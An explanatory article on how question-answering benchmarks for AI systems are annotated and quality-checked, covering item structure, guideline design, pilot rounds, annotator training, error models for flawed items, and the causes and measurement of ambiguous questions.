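# Annotation Guidelines and Quality Control for Question-Answering Benchmarks

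## What does a question-answering benchmark consist of, and how do flawed questions distort its scores?

A question-answering benchmark is a set of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to score AI systems. A grader compares each of the system's responses with the reference answer, and the score is usually the share of correct responses. Examples include GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, treats each benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving the word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer.

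Builders wrote new questions by hand for 43.3% of those benchmarks, making this the most common source of questions. The value of such a benchmark depends heavily on its annotators, who write, answer, label or check the questions, and on the annotation guidelines, the written rules they follow.

### The parts of an item

A benchmark item is a question, its reference answer and anything else the builders attach to it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test of short factual recall that OpenAI released in late 2024. In one SimpleQA item, the question is how many UN Volunteers worked in 54 UN missions, agencies, funds and programs in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282.

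Besides those two lines, each item has two to four web links to supporting sources, and tags for topic and answer type (here "number") that a ChatGPT model added afterwards. Another ChatGPT model grades the whole benchmark. It receives a response and the reference answer and outputs "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Its rules affect every item because they determine how close a response has to be to the reference answer, in this case 8,282.

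Other builders keep more information about each item. In ListQA, where each answer is a list of three to ten facts from Wikipedia tables, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) store the source page, the topic, the time range, the question type and whether the order of the list matters. In *HLE-Verified*, an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each item into problem, final answer and rationale (the worked solution) and judged these separately, since a well-posed problem can have a wrong answer. *SciDocBench* (2026), a benchmark on reading scientific papers, has the fullest record, which includes identifiers for the author and the reviewer, the place in the paper where a checker can verify the answer, four verbatim model responses, and the final decision on the item.

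Those identifiers help auditors trace problems to individual annotators. OpenAI released SimpleQA without them, so when auditors later found clusters of near-identical questions, they suspected that a single annotator had written each cluster but could not check.

### From writing to audit

SimpleQA's annotators had to write questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and link to a page that supported the answer. While writing, they saw responses from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. This rule is a model-failure filter. Automatic checks then flagged questions that broke other rules, such as those missing a unit, and sent them back to the writer.

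The builders then had a second annotator review each question by answering it without seeing the reference answer. They removed the item if the two answers differed, if the reviewer thought the question had several answers or one that might change, or if the links came from fewer than two website domains. This left 4,326 items. As a last check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of them, and from the mismatches the builders estimated that about 3% of items had real problems.

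The stages differ from project to project. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran two pilot rounds before the main writing began, and their reviewers corrected most flagged items, discarding only those that needed heavy rework. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024), which surveys the literature and several hundred dataset papers, recommends working in batches. After each batch, someone evaluates the annotations and the team fixes the texts, guidelines or training before the next batch starts, so that a bad rule affects only one batch.

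Benchmarks are often revised after release. A year after SimpleQA appeared, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000 items for *SimpleQA Verified*. Most of the removed items shared a source with another item, closely resembled one, came from publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their pages, or belonged to a category with too many items, so the size of the cut doesn't show how many items had errors. The check for conflicting sources removed only 145.

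For the UN Volunteers item, the auditors kept the question and the figure but changed the grading. OpenAI's grader had required a match to the last significant figure, so a response of 8,333 counted as incorrect. The new reference answer accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, about 1% either way, so the same response now counts as correct. This partly repairs the item, since a system that answers 8,333 knows roughly what the figure is but has not recalled it. The new tolerances can also conflict with a question's wording. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but its accepted range is more than 200,000 visitors wide. Rewriting the numeric answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions.

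### Labelling text and producing it

Building such an item involves two kinds of work. Klie and colleagues distinguish labelling, in which people add information to existing text, from text production, in which they write something new, such as a question with its answer. Writing the UN Volunteers question was text production, and tagging it as "politics" was labelling.

The distinction matters because inter-annotator agreement, the most familiar quality check in the field, works for labelling but mostly fails for production. It measures how far people agree when they judge the same items independently. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) treats agreement among independent observers as the key to reliability and requires that the observers describe the same units.

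When two annotators label sentences such as "8,282 volunteers served in 2019" as politics or sport, one can count how often they agree over a few hundred sentences. When they each write a question about the same UN report, one may ask about the number of volunteers and the other about the head of the programme. The questions differ, but the annotators have not disagreed, so agreement cannot be counted. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran therefore call kappa, an agreement score corrected for chance, inapplicable to their own work.

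Whether annotation counts as labeling or writing depends on the annotator's job, not the benchmark, and a single item can involve both. An item's tags are labels, and so is a reviewer's verdict of "sound" or "flawed". Blind re-answering falls between the two. The second annotator writes an answer, but because someone else has already set the question, the two answers can be compared.

### Four quality aspects, and the difference between reliability and validity

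Klie and colleagues name four aspects of quality that a dataset project should aim for. They wrote mainly about labels, so the aspects need some adapting to apply to questions.

Stability means that the output does not drift over time. If an annotator writes "in what year" in the first week and only "when" in the sixth, half of the later questions may accept a date, a year or an occasion. Reproducibility means that different annotators with the same documentation deliver the same results. Question writers can hardly be expected to produce identical questions, so for them it means at most questions of the same kind and soundness. Accuracy means that labels and texts follow the guidelines and match the intended outcome. Unbiasedness means that there are no systematic errors, though there may be random ones.

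A benchmark can be accurate but biased. Haas and colleagues counted 119 SimpleQA questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, 2.7% of the set. Even if every date is correct, that share of the score depends on one narrow topic in local history.

Reliability covers stability, reproducibility and accuracy. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff ranks stability as the weakest evidence of reliability and accuracy as the strongest. Measuring accuracy requires a trusted standard, which seldom exists in his field, the analysis of texts, so he settles for reproducibility. Accuracy is easier to check in factual benchmarks because each reference answer has a source that a checker can open.

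Data are valid if they capture what they are supposed to capture. Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, which they say cannot be measured directly. Two annotators who open the same mistaken web page will agree perfectly and both be wrong. This could easily happen in a case that SimpleQA's final check turned up, where history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. The rule about two website domains makes a shared error less likely but cannot prevent one when one site has copied from another.

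Validity also applies to the score as a whole, and reviewing individual items is not enough to establish it. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon it is meant to represent. Even if every SimpleQA item were flawless, the score would measure only short answers to short factual questions, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether that skill correlates with getting the facts right in a long text.

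### What flawed items do to a score

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguous questions, incorrect reference answers and flawed scoring rules as sources of measurement error unrelated to the ability being tested. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an incorrect reference answer. A word problem begins with 14 bags of cookies, then gives some numbers of cookies and candies, and ends by asking for the number of bags. The reference answer is 2, so a system that correctly answers 14 loses the point.

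Let r be the share of items with a wrong reference answer, s the system's score on sound items and f its score on flawed ones. Then

observed score = (1 − r) × s + r × f

Suppose a model is marked correct on 90% of sound questions (s) and 5% of flawed ones (f), and 10% of the benchmark's questions are flawed (r). The sound questions contribute 81 points to its score and the flawed ones contribute 0.5, so the observed score is 81.5%. This is 8.5 points below the model's score on sound questions, a loss equal to r × (s − f).

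f can be above zero because a system may make the same mistake as the annotator, or may have met the faulty answer in its training data. The 5% is an assumption and perhaps too low, since models scored roughly 8% to 20% on the items of Humanity's Last Exam whose problem or answer Zhai and colleagues later corrected, before those corrections were made. Ambiguity lowers the score less than a wrong answer does. If a question has two equally natural readings and the system picks one at random, f is around 50%, and the same calculation gives 86%.

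Flawed items can change how systems rank because f varies between systems. If f were the same for all of them, flawed items would only compress the scores. Systems at 90% and 96% on sound items would score 81.5% and 86.9%, still in the right order. But a weaker system, at 88% on sound items, could have memorised part of the answer key, mistakes included, and so reach 30% on the flawed ones. Its observed score would be 82.2%, above the system that gets 90% on sound items. Something like this may happen in practice. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) studied a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects and found that in law and formal logic some models did as well on flawed items as on sound ones, or better, which they read as a possible sign of memorisation. Guessing can also raise f in multiple-choice tests. When a question has four options and a wrong key, a system that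 guesses at random still matches the key a quarter of the time, while a system that knows the subject almost never does.

Flawed items distort scores most near the top of the scale. The table keeps r at 10% and f at 5% and varies only the score on sound items.

| Score on sound items | Observed score | Points lost | Share of recorded failures that fall on flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.5% | 1.5 | 12% |
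| 50% | 45.5% | 4.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 51% |
| 99% | 89.6% | 9.4 | 91% |

Flawed questions account for a small share of a weak system's recorded errors but most of a strong system's. A perfect system would score only 90.5%.

Vendrow and colleagues describe benchmark scores levelling off, often around 90% to 95%, after which researchers attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and move on to a harder test. Bad labels did account for more than half of the failures in most of the fifteen older benchmarks they re-examined, but many others were real model errors. Most of the models they tested, including some of the strongest of early 2025, failed a simple question about whether a pen or a cup of coffee had become full of ink. A flawed benchmark hides such failures because nobody can tell them apart from label errors without inspecting the individual questions. It also stops distinguishing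 the best systems from each other, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) treats as saturation, where the leading models' scores are so close that evaluation noise hides the differences.

A given number of flawed items does more harm when concentrated in one subject. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all questions in the 57-subject test they examined contain errors, but they found errors in 57% of their Virology sample. If a system again scores 90% on sound items and 5% on flawed ones, the formula gives 84.5% for the whole test and 41.6% for Virology. A reader of the subject scores would wrongly conclude that the system knows little virology.

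The real gap was smaller, because many of the flawed questions were only unclear and models could still give the expected answer. Even so, removing the flawed questions moved one model from 16th place in the subject to first. Errors in a single subject have little effect on the overall average. If every subject counts equally and the other 56 are sound, a Virology score of 41.6% instead of 90% lowers the average by less than one percentage point.

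## How are annotation guidelines written and tested?

Many flaws enter a benchmark when people write its questions, so builders try to prevent them with written rules. Klie and colleagues distinguish the annotation scheme, which defines the available fields and labels, from the guideline, which explains how to fill them in. ListQA's scheme, for example, includes a field for whether the order of the answer matters. Annotators also need a rule for filling it in, so that they mark order as important for a question about the first eight presidents of the US Senate but not for one about the losing nominees for an MTV award.

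When annotators keep making the same mistake, the team can change either the guideline or the label scheme. If annotators cannot agree whether questions about former presidents belong under "politics" or "history", the team can add a rule to the guideline, for instance that anything before 1990 counts as history, or merge the two labels in the scheme. A rule keeps the labels separate but only works if annotators remember it. Merging the labels ends the confusion immediately, but the team can no longer report separate scores for the two subjects.

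### The parts of a working guideline

Guidelines for crowdworkers often fit on the task screen, while those for complex projects can run to many pages. An early full example is *Tutorials and Guidelines* (Malakasiotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 2013), written for BioASQ, a contest for systems that answer biomedical questions. It sets out eight steps for the experts who would write the questions. The expert writes a question, lists relevant terms, searches the literature and several databases, selects promising results and extracts useful passages. If the passages aren't enough, the expert revises the search. In the last two steps, the expert writes a short exact answer, such as "yes" or the name of a virus, and a one-paragraph answer for other experts in the field.

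A statement of purpose helps annotators with cases that no rule covers. BioASQ's questions had to reflect real information needs from the experts' own research or diagnosis. None of the eight steps mentions trivia about the people who discovered a virus, but an expert who remembers this purpose can see that such questions do not belong.

Hard requirements are conditions that every item must meet, and they work best when a second person can check them. BioASQ required each question to make sense without reference to any other, and each answer to rest on the extracted passages instead of the expert's own experience. A second person can check both, while an instruction to write interesting questions would be much harder to enforce.

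Rules are easier to apply alongside examples that break them. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) describes MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents. Annotators had to write questions that pick out one answer without revealing where it is. "What is the title of this document?" fails because the collection has 800 documents, and "What is the email on page 4?" fails because it gives away the location. The acceptable version asks for the email address of Site Director William Wood. However, writers may copy such examples too closely.

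Guidelines need to settle borderline cases even when either choice would be defensible. If the same fact appears on several pages, MADQA's annotators record only the most plausible or the first occurrence. BioASQ's experts had to extract every useful passage, even when the passages repeated each other. Either convention works if everybody follows it, but the choice can affect scores. MADQA measures how far the pages that a system cites overlap with the recorded ones, so a system that finds the same fact on a different page can lose credit. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 423 difficult web-search questions in 13 languages, did not let annotators rely on an isolated social media post by an individual user but did let them use one from an institution's official account.

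Question writers also need permission to abandon a question. BioASQ asked each expert for at least 30 questions, including at least five of each of four types. A quota like this tempts people to submit doubtful questions. The experts therefore had to discard a question if repeated searches did not find enough information or if published findings on the answer seemed to conflict.

Reviewers also need rules, mainly a fixed list of error types. ListQA's reviewers used seven: typos or grammar, vague wording, problems with sub-lists, inaccurate data, missing items, wrong year ranges and wrong order. A shared list lets the team count errors by type and see which rule needs work. ListQA's reviewers flagged vague wording more often than anything except typos, which suggests that telling writers to be unambiguous was not enough.

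### ListQA's seven requirements

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran published the guideline for ListQA in October 2026. It has seven core requirements, and most of them come with a reason.

Every answer must be a list of three to ten elements in a rigid format. An item with only one or two elements would be close to ordinary single-answer question answering, while one with more than ten would test exhaustive enumeration and be hard to read. The rigid format lets a pattern-matching program split each answer into elements, which a language model then grades one by one.

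Questions must be closed-ended and objective. "What are the top 10 vegan restaurants in New York City?" does not qualify because the answer depends on which ranking you use. Naming the ranking would not help much, since the question would then test whether a system had seen one particular website.

Annotators must take their questions from Wikipedia tables. Several rows of a table can meet one condition, which naturally yields a list. Wikipedia is also a common source of training text for language models, which makes the comparison between them fairer. However, reviewers checked only the table for missing items, so a system loses points for naming a correct item that isn't in the table.

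The guideline requires questions of varying difficulty. Simple questions ask for entities from one column. Harder ones combine several columns, ask for details about each entity, or exclude some entities, such as all publishers with "entertainment" in their names. The guideline gives no reason for this requirement, but the results provide one, since every model did worse on the harder type and a set with only one type would have hidden the difference.

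The remaining requirements concern time. Questions need explicit time limits where relevant. The answer to "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations?" changes when a branch opens or closes, whereas the list of branches that opened from 2000 to 2024 stays the same. This matters more for lists than for single facts, since one outdated entry makes the whole reference answer wrong. Questions must also be spread over the years 2000 to 2024, with more weight on recent ones, because models have seen less text about recent events. Every question must be answerable as of December 31, 2024, so checkers can verify all the answers as of the same date.

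Some of these requirements leave room for disagreement. The spread over time should favour recent years without being "lopsided", but the guideline gives no number for either. This rule and the one on varying difficulty also apply to the whole set, so an individual writer can't tell whether they are being followed. This may be why ListQA's reviewers had no error category for either rule. The instruction to mark ordered lists appears elsewhere in the paper but is not among the seven requirements.

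### Rules from experience and rules from education

Annotation rules come from several sources. BioASQ's builders watched two biomedical experts search for information and based their steps on what the experts did. ListQA's format rule comes from its grading software, and its time rules address answers going out of date in older benchmarks. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite an estimate that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive items in popular factual datasets already have outdated answers. Klie and colleagues recommend adapting existing guidelines instead of starting from scratch.

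*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) applied 19 rules for multiple-choice questions, taken from a rubric that educators have used for two decades, to existing benchmarks. Some rules concern the wording, such as avoiding vague terms like "mostly". Others concern the options: exactly one must be correct, the wrong ones must be plausible, and numbers should be in order. For each rule, language models received a definition, three questions that broke the rule and three that did not, then judged up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks.

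In education, a question that breaks two or more of these rules counts as unacceptable. By that standard, Balepur and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions are unacceptable in seven of the 12 benchmarks. Benchmarks that reuse student exams had far fewer violations than those produced by crowdworkers or automatic methods. Ten AI models averaged 84% on the acceptable questions and 75% on the unacceptable ones. Removing the unacceptable questions moved some models by two places in the ranking, which changed the ranking more than removing the same number at random did. The gap in accuracy does not prove that bad writing caused the errors, since badly written questions may also be harder for other reasons.

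The judges are only moderately reliable. Two people who labelled the same sample agreed more than 80% of the time on each type of flaw. Kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) between the best models and the human labels for writing errors was about 0.5 on AI benchmarks and about 0.3 on student exams. The best model matched the human label 82% of the time on the AI benchmarks, but labelling every case as sound would have matched it 74% of the time.

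Small error rates also add up over 19 rules. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound cases under each rule, and these errors are independent, a flawless question has about a 25% chance of getting at least two flags and counting as unacceptable. At 10%, the chance is about 58%. The judges also miss real violations, which lowers the share of questions counted as unacceptable, but shares above 90% still deserve some caution.

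Many of the 19 rules concern answer options and do not apply to open questions, but the wording rules do. Ambiguous questions, indirect questions and unclear language were among the five most common violations in both student exams and the other benchmarks.

### Drafting, pilots and revision

Guideline writers cannot tell whether a rule works until other people try to follow it. Klie and colleagues recommend that project managers or experts run the first pilot, and that the team then repeat it with the kind of annotators who will do the main work. The second pilot matters because experts may fill gaps in the guideline with knowledge they never wrote down. Pilots should include as many difficult cases as possible, since easy ones reveal few gaps. They also show how long an item takes, and so what the project will cost.

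BioASQ's builders asked every member of their expert team to write one question under a draft guideline and send comments. They revised the draft for the contest's first year, and in December 2013 Malakasiotis and colleagues revised it again for the second.

| | Pilot draft | January 2013 | December 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per expert | 1 | At least 30 | At least 50 |
| Articles that a question should retrieve | 10–20 | 10–60 | 10–60 |
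| Example of an open-ended question | What do you know about the H1N1 virus? | What is the treatment of infectious mononucleosis? | What is the treatment of infectious mononucleosis? |
| Extracted passages | Coloured as key or supplementary | Any useful text, with approximate boundaries | Whole sentences only |

The H1N1 question could take a sentence or a book to answer, while a question about the treatment of one disease can be answered in a paragraph. The draft had experts revise their searches until they had enough material, and the January version also let them discard the question. The December version added two examples. It classed a question about the differences between two machine-learning methods as unsuitable, although biologists use both, and a question about how one of them helps to predict genes as suitable. The examples were probably a response to questions that experts had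 submitted in the first year.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran left their pilot questions out of the finished benchmark. Writers are still learning during a pilot and the rules may still change, so keeping the questions would mix in items written under earlier rules. But discarding them wastes paid work, and a team could instead review them again under the final guideline. The loss was probably small for ListQA, which has more than 9,000 questions. Discarding a pilot would be a far greater loss for HyperBrowseComp, where each of the 423 questions took painstaking work.

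Changing a rule is easier right after the pilot than later, because the team may have to recheck every question already written. Suppose a team plans 1,000 questions and decides after 600 that every question about an office-holder needs a date. Rereading all 600 to find the affected ones takes 50 hours at five minutes each. After a pilot of 50 questions, the same job takes about four hours. If the team skips the rereading, early and late items follow different rules. This inconsistency is especially misleading when the team works through topics in order, since a difference between two topic scores may then come from the rule change. Some changes need no rework. For example, old items all remain valid if the team raises the maximum length of a list, though some may not if the team lowers it.

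For Klie and colleagues' survey, one member of the team labelled 591 papers while still extending the set of labels, then went through all the papers again to make the early labels consistent with the later ones. The labelling took more than 100 hours.

Standards can also shift without anyone rewriting a rule. The HyperBrowseComp team regularly discussed the partly finished set, identified weaknesses in current AI models, and used them to write increasingly hard questions. This probably made the benchmark a better stress test, but later items are likely to be harder than earlier ones. If work on some languages started later, scores are not quite comparable across languages.

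### Choosing and training the writers

HyperBrowseComp needed native or near-native speakers of 13 languages, and its builders trained them. They presented the guideline, took questions and shared the slides. Candidates then wrote sample questions, and a member of the core team approved the questions or explained what was wrong. Validators came from the writers who consistently produced good questions.

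MADQA put more weight on selecting annotators. The research team hired a data company whose employees had experience with questions about PDF documents, and gave 20 candidates the same guideline and documents. GPT-5 tried to answer each question from the pages that the candidate had listed as evidence, and a person reviewed the questions on which it failed. Only candidates with no errors in the manual review joined the project. During the main annotation work, an expert from the research team ruled on unclear cases as they came up.

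A zero-error rule is stricter on a longer test. An annotator who gets 5% of questions wrong has a 36% chance of passing a test of 20 questions and an 8% chance of passing one of 50. The automatic check could also miss questions that the guideline forbids, such as "What is the title of this document?", which GPT-5 could easily answer because it received the right pages. HyperBrowseComp's method depends on the judgement of the core team, but a candidate who misreads a rule gets a second chance, and the team learns which rules people misread. Rulings made during the work, as at MADQA, settle cases quickly, but they help people who later extend the benchmark only if somebody adds them to the guideline.

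Most published projects report less preparation than this. Klie and colleagues surveyed 591 papers and found 298 in which people had labelled or written the data. Of these, 22% reported a pilot, 18% training, and 18% a qualification test. About 60% described their scheme, showed the annotation screen or published their guidelines in some form, although several pointed to supplementary material that Klie and colleagues could not find. Only one paper reported training experts, even though experts in a subject may not know a project's annotation rules.

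These figures cover only what papers mention, and some authors may have thought a pilot too ordinary to report. But the sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences, so the share for datasets in general may be even lower. The papers also date from 2022 or earlier. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-study in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement between annotators. This is weak evidence about question writing, where agreement mostly cannot be measured. Klie and colleagues also concede that few studies have tested how much any of these practices improves quality.

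### Checking during writing or afterwards

A team with a limited budget has to decide when to check annotations. Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines*, argue for checking early. They consider video annotation, in which a model draws boxes around objects, a person corrects them and a reviewer checks the result. An automatic check can run before the person starts, after the person finishes or after the review. Their main argument is an analogy with software, where one study found that defects cost four to five times more to fix in testing than in design.

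They also give a simple model of how errors survive:

final error rate = starting error rate × (1 − check's catch rate) × (1 − annotator's catch rate) × (1 − reviewer's catch rate)

Suppose 15% of the boxes start out wrong, the check catches 60% of errors, and the annotator and the reviewer each catch half of the errors that reach them. The final error rate is 15% × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.5%. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the check lowers the final rate equally at any stage if its catch rate stays the same. Its position affects only the amount of work. An early check saves people from working on items that are already wrong, though each false alarm causes unnecessary rework.

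Kothari and colleagues call their position an untested hypothesis and know of no study that has measured whether catch rates differ between stages. They surveyed 47 papers on annotation quality from 2022 to 2024 and found only two that stated when checks took place, both surveys by Klie and co-authors. This shows that researchers rarely report timing, not that early checks are better. Kothari and colleagues also cite a study of 57,648 images in which better instructions helped more than extra checks. They rightly reply that the study is about whether to check, not when, but it still suggests spending money on the guideline first.

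The model fits question writing badly. There is usually no machine draft to check, so the errors begin with the writer, and the model's fixed catch rates don't account for writers learning. An expert who misread a rule in BioASQ's pilot spoiled one question, but the same misreading could have spoiled 30 if nobody had noticed until the end. Preventing such repeated errors is probably the best reason to check writers early. Checks can also be part of the writing. Under BioASQ's December guideline, experts look for database concepts that closely match a question's terms before they extract passages or write an answer, and a question with no such match is unsuitable.

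Other checks are possible only after the questions are written. After completing MADQA, its builders rechecked the questions that no baseline model or human tester had answered correctly. They replaced fewer than 1% of items, mostly because of typos, and extended the reference answers of fewer than 5%.

Repairing questions late can also introduce new errors. Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and told them which rules each question broke. The share of questions with two or more violations fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the questions gained a new violation. Some of these new violations may be false alarms, since the same imperfect judges counted them.

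## What makes a question ambiguous, and which rules prevent it?

Vague wording was among the most common problems in ListQA. Reviewers flagged it in 2,502 of the 10,032 questions that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran collected. To prevent it, benchmark builders need a definition of vague wording that writers and reviewers apply in the same way, and a rule for each common cause.

### Ambiguity as a conflict between answers

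An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings whose answers are incompatible. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, argue that earlier methods for detecting ambiguity were wrong to rely on how varied the answers were. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, all of which are true of the same building. Lee and colleagues instead ask whether two answers could appear in one response without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. Rome and Italy could, but Tbilisi and Atlanta could not as answers to "What is the capital of Georgia?"

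They used the test to build QuireQA, a set of 4,703 questions sorted into four classes:

- **Surface-detectable ambiguity.** The wording alone shows that something is missing, as in "what is the" or "who sings this".
- **Knowledge-dependent ambiguity.** The question is well formed, but someone who knows the subject sees several readings. "What does Billy Preston play?" has the answer "piano" for the musician and "basketball" for the athlete.
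- **Closed unambiguity.** The question has one reading, and its answers come down to one fact or a limited set. The Colosseum question belongs here.
- **Open unambiguity.** The question has one reading but any number of compatible answers, as in "How should I organize my desk?"

Benchmark writers seldom submit fragments like "what is the", but they do write questions that make sense only beside the document they are reading, such as "What is the title of this document?", which MADQA's guideline forbids. A reviewer who doesn't have the document open will notice this problem at once. Knowledge-dependent ambiguity is harder to catch because a writer who has heard of only one Billy Preston won't realize that the name could refer to someone else.

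Software also has more trouble detecting ambiguity that depends on background knowledge. Lee and colleagues built a detector that generates candidate answers, checks which pairs contradict each other, and then assigns a class. On a 0–100 scale that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 99.8 on surface-detectable ambiguity but only 65.9 on knowledge-dependent ambiguity, even when given relevant background passages. The detector used Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, and stronger models would probably do better. Still, the gap suggests that benchmark builders can leave malformed questions to software and should have reviewers spend their time looking for other readings.

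People can apply the four classes fairly consistently. When two of the paper's authors sorted 150 questions independently, they agreed on 88%. But they had helped devise the scheme, so hired annotators might agree less often.

### Problems that resemble ambiguity

A question with several compatible answers is not ambiguous, but it can still be a bad benchmark item. If the reference answer to the Colosseum question is "Rome", a grader may mark "Italy" as wrong. Wei and colleagues give a similar example from their SimpleQA instructions, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", which can be correctly answered with "Chicago" or with the name of a law firm, Sidley & Austin. They later found flawed questions in SimpleQA, including one about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition. It was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. A benchmark with one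 reference answer per question therefore needs a stricter rule than "avoid ambiguity". The wording must specify the kind of answer wanted and its level of detail.

Open-ended questions are an extreme case. Nobody can list every good way to organize a desk, so Lee and colleagues stored one representative answer for each such question. That is enough for a study of ambiguity, but a grader that compared responses with that one answer would reject most good responses.

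A question with a false premise has one reading but no true answer. "In what year did Richard Nixon begin his third term as president?" is clear, but Nixon never had a third term, and adding detail won't fix the question. The writer can correct the premise or drop the question. A benchmark builder who wants to test whether systems notice false premises can also keep it, with "Nixon had no third term" as the reference answer.

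Questions on which reputable sources conflict, like the one about Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, usually have one meaning and one true answer, but the annotator can't establish which source is right. Rewording the question doesn't settle a disagreement about a date, though it can help when the sources are measuring different things. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, examined InfoSeek, a set of questions about pictures that systems answer using Wikipedia. Its reference answer for the weight of a McLaren sports car was 1,302 kg, while the Wikipedia article said 1,301 kg. They corrected the figure and changed the question to ask for the dry weight, since a car weighs more with its fluids.

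### Common causes

Most ambiguous questions lack a detail that the writer took for granted. The examples in this table come from Ma and colleagues and from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), an early study of ambiguity in real search questions.

| What is unclear | Question | Possible answers | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career? | 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr., 91.5 for Clay Matthews III (both American football players) | Give the full name |
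| Time | When does the new Family Guy season come out? | September 2016 for season 15, October 2017 for season 16 | Give the season number |
| Place | When did the first Harry Potter film come out? | 4 November 2001 at the London premiere, 16 November 2001 in UK and US cinemas | Name the premiere or the country |
| Level of detail | When is the mating period of this bird? | Spring, March to April, or at about one year old | Ask for the season |
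| Attribute or unit | How big can this plant become? | A height or a diameter | Ask for the height in metres |

The bird question has two problems. "Spring" and "March to April" are compatible answers that differ in detail, while "at about one year old" comes from reading the question as being about the bird's age rather than the time of year.

Min and colleagues sorted 100 ambiguous questions by cause, and some had more than one cause. The most common, at 39%, was an unclear event. For example, a question about a television couple's wedding could refer to either of two weddings. Unclear properties followed at 27%, such as whether an episode count includes a bonus episode. Unclear entities accounted for 23%, unclear answer types for 16% and missing times for 13%. Another 3% combined several questions in one. Many of the ambiguities became apparent only after someone had researched the question.

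Technical questions can be ambiguous because of their notation, missing premises, or an unclear answer format. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which describes a collection of hard mathematics questions, told contributors that models should not fail only because they mistook a variable called π for the number π. The review manual in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of specialist knowledge, requires the question to include every necessary premise. Reviewers for *SciDocBench* also check that the requested output format is unambiguous, because a system that understands the question can still lose the point by giving a percentage when the reference answer is a fraction.

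### How common ambiguity is

Min and colleagues studied 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, taken from Natural Questions, an earlier dataset that treated each question as having a single answer. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer. If they found more than one, they wrote a version of the question for each answer, changing the wording as little as possible. For questions with words like "new", they wrote versions for up to three of the most recent events before January 1, 2018.

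Two workers searched independently for each question in the development and test sets, which have about 2,000 questions each. A third worker reviewed and combined their work unless the two had given exactly the same answers. Only one worker handled each of the 10,036 training questions, without review.

The workers found several answers for about half of the development questions, 56% of the test questions and 47% of the training questions. The test set contained more difficult questions, and Min and colleagues attribute the lower share in the training set to having only one worker per question, who would have missed some readings. So the measured share depends on how thoroughly workers search. Two workers who searched for the same question often found different answers, and their answer lists scored 60.8 out of 100 for overlap.

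Later work showed that the crowdworkers also listed readings that the questions didn't support. For *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) built AmbigQA-HQ, a cleaner set of 100 questions, by taking 96 from AmbigQA and writing four. They kept a question only if its original wording supported more than one answer. They kept "When did the Ottoman Empire take over Palestine?" because the empire did so twice. They rejected "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" because one of its supposed readings asked for the first woman to do so, which is a different question. They also rejected a question about when and where the Winter Olympics began, which has two parts, and one about the latest iPhone software, which has one answer at any given time.

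AmbigQA-HQ cannot be used to estimate how many AmbigQA questions had only one reading, because Tang and colleagues selected good examples and did not measure the error rate. Lee and colleagues re-examined 1,679 AmbigQA questions while building QuireQA, and changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. They ended up with 414 ambiguous questions, so about 605 had that label before, and roughly a third of those lost it. If the same were true of the whole dataset, the share of ambiguous search questions would fall from about a half to about a third. This estimate is rough because Lee and colleagues balanced their sample across classes and had already removed questions whose answers change over time.

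Much of this correction comes from a difference in definition. For "Who sings A Crazy Little Thing Called Love?", Lee and colleagues count the band and its vocalist as two aspects of one answer. Min and colleagues count a similar question about a hymn as ambiguous because either the group or its lead singer could be the answer. For a benchmark with a single reference answer, Min and colleagues' stricter view is safer.

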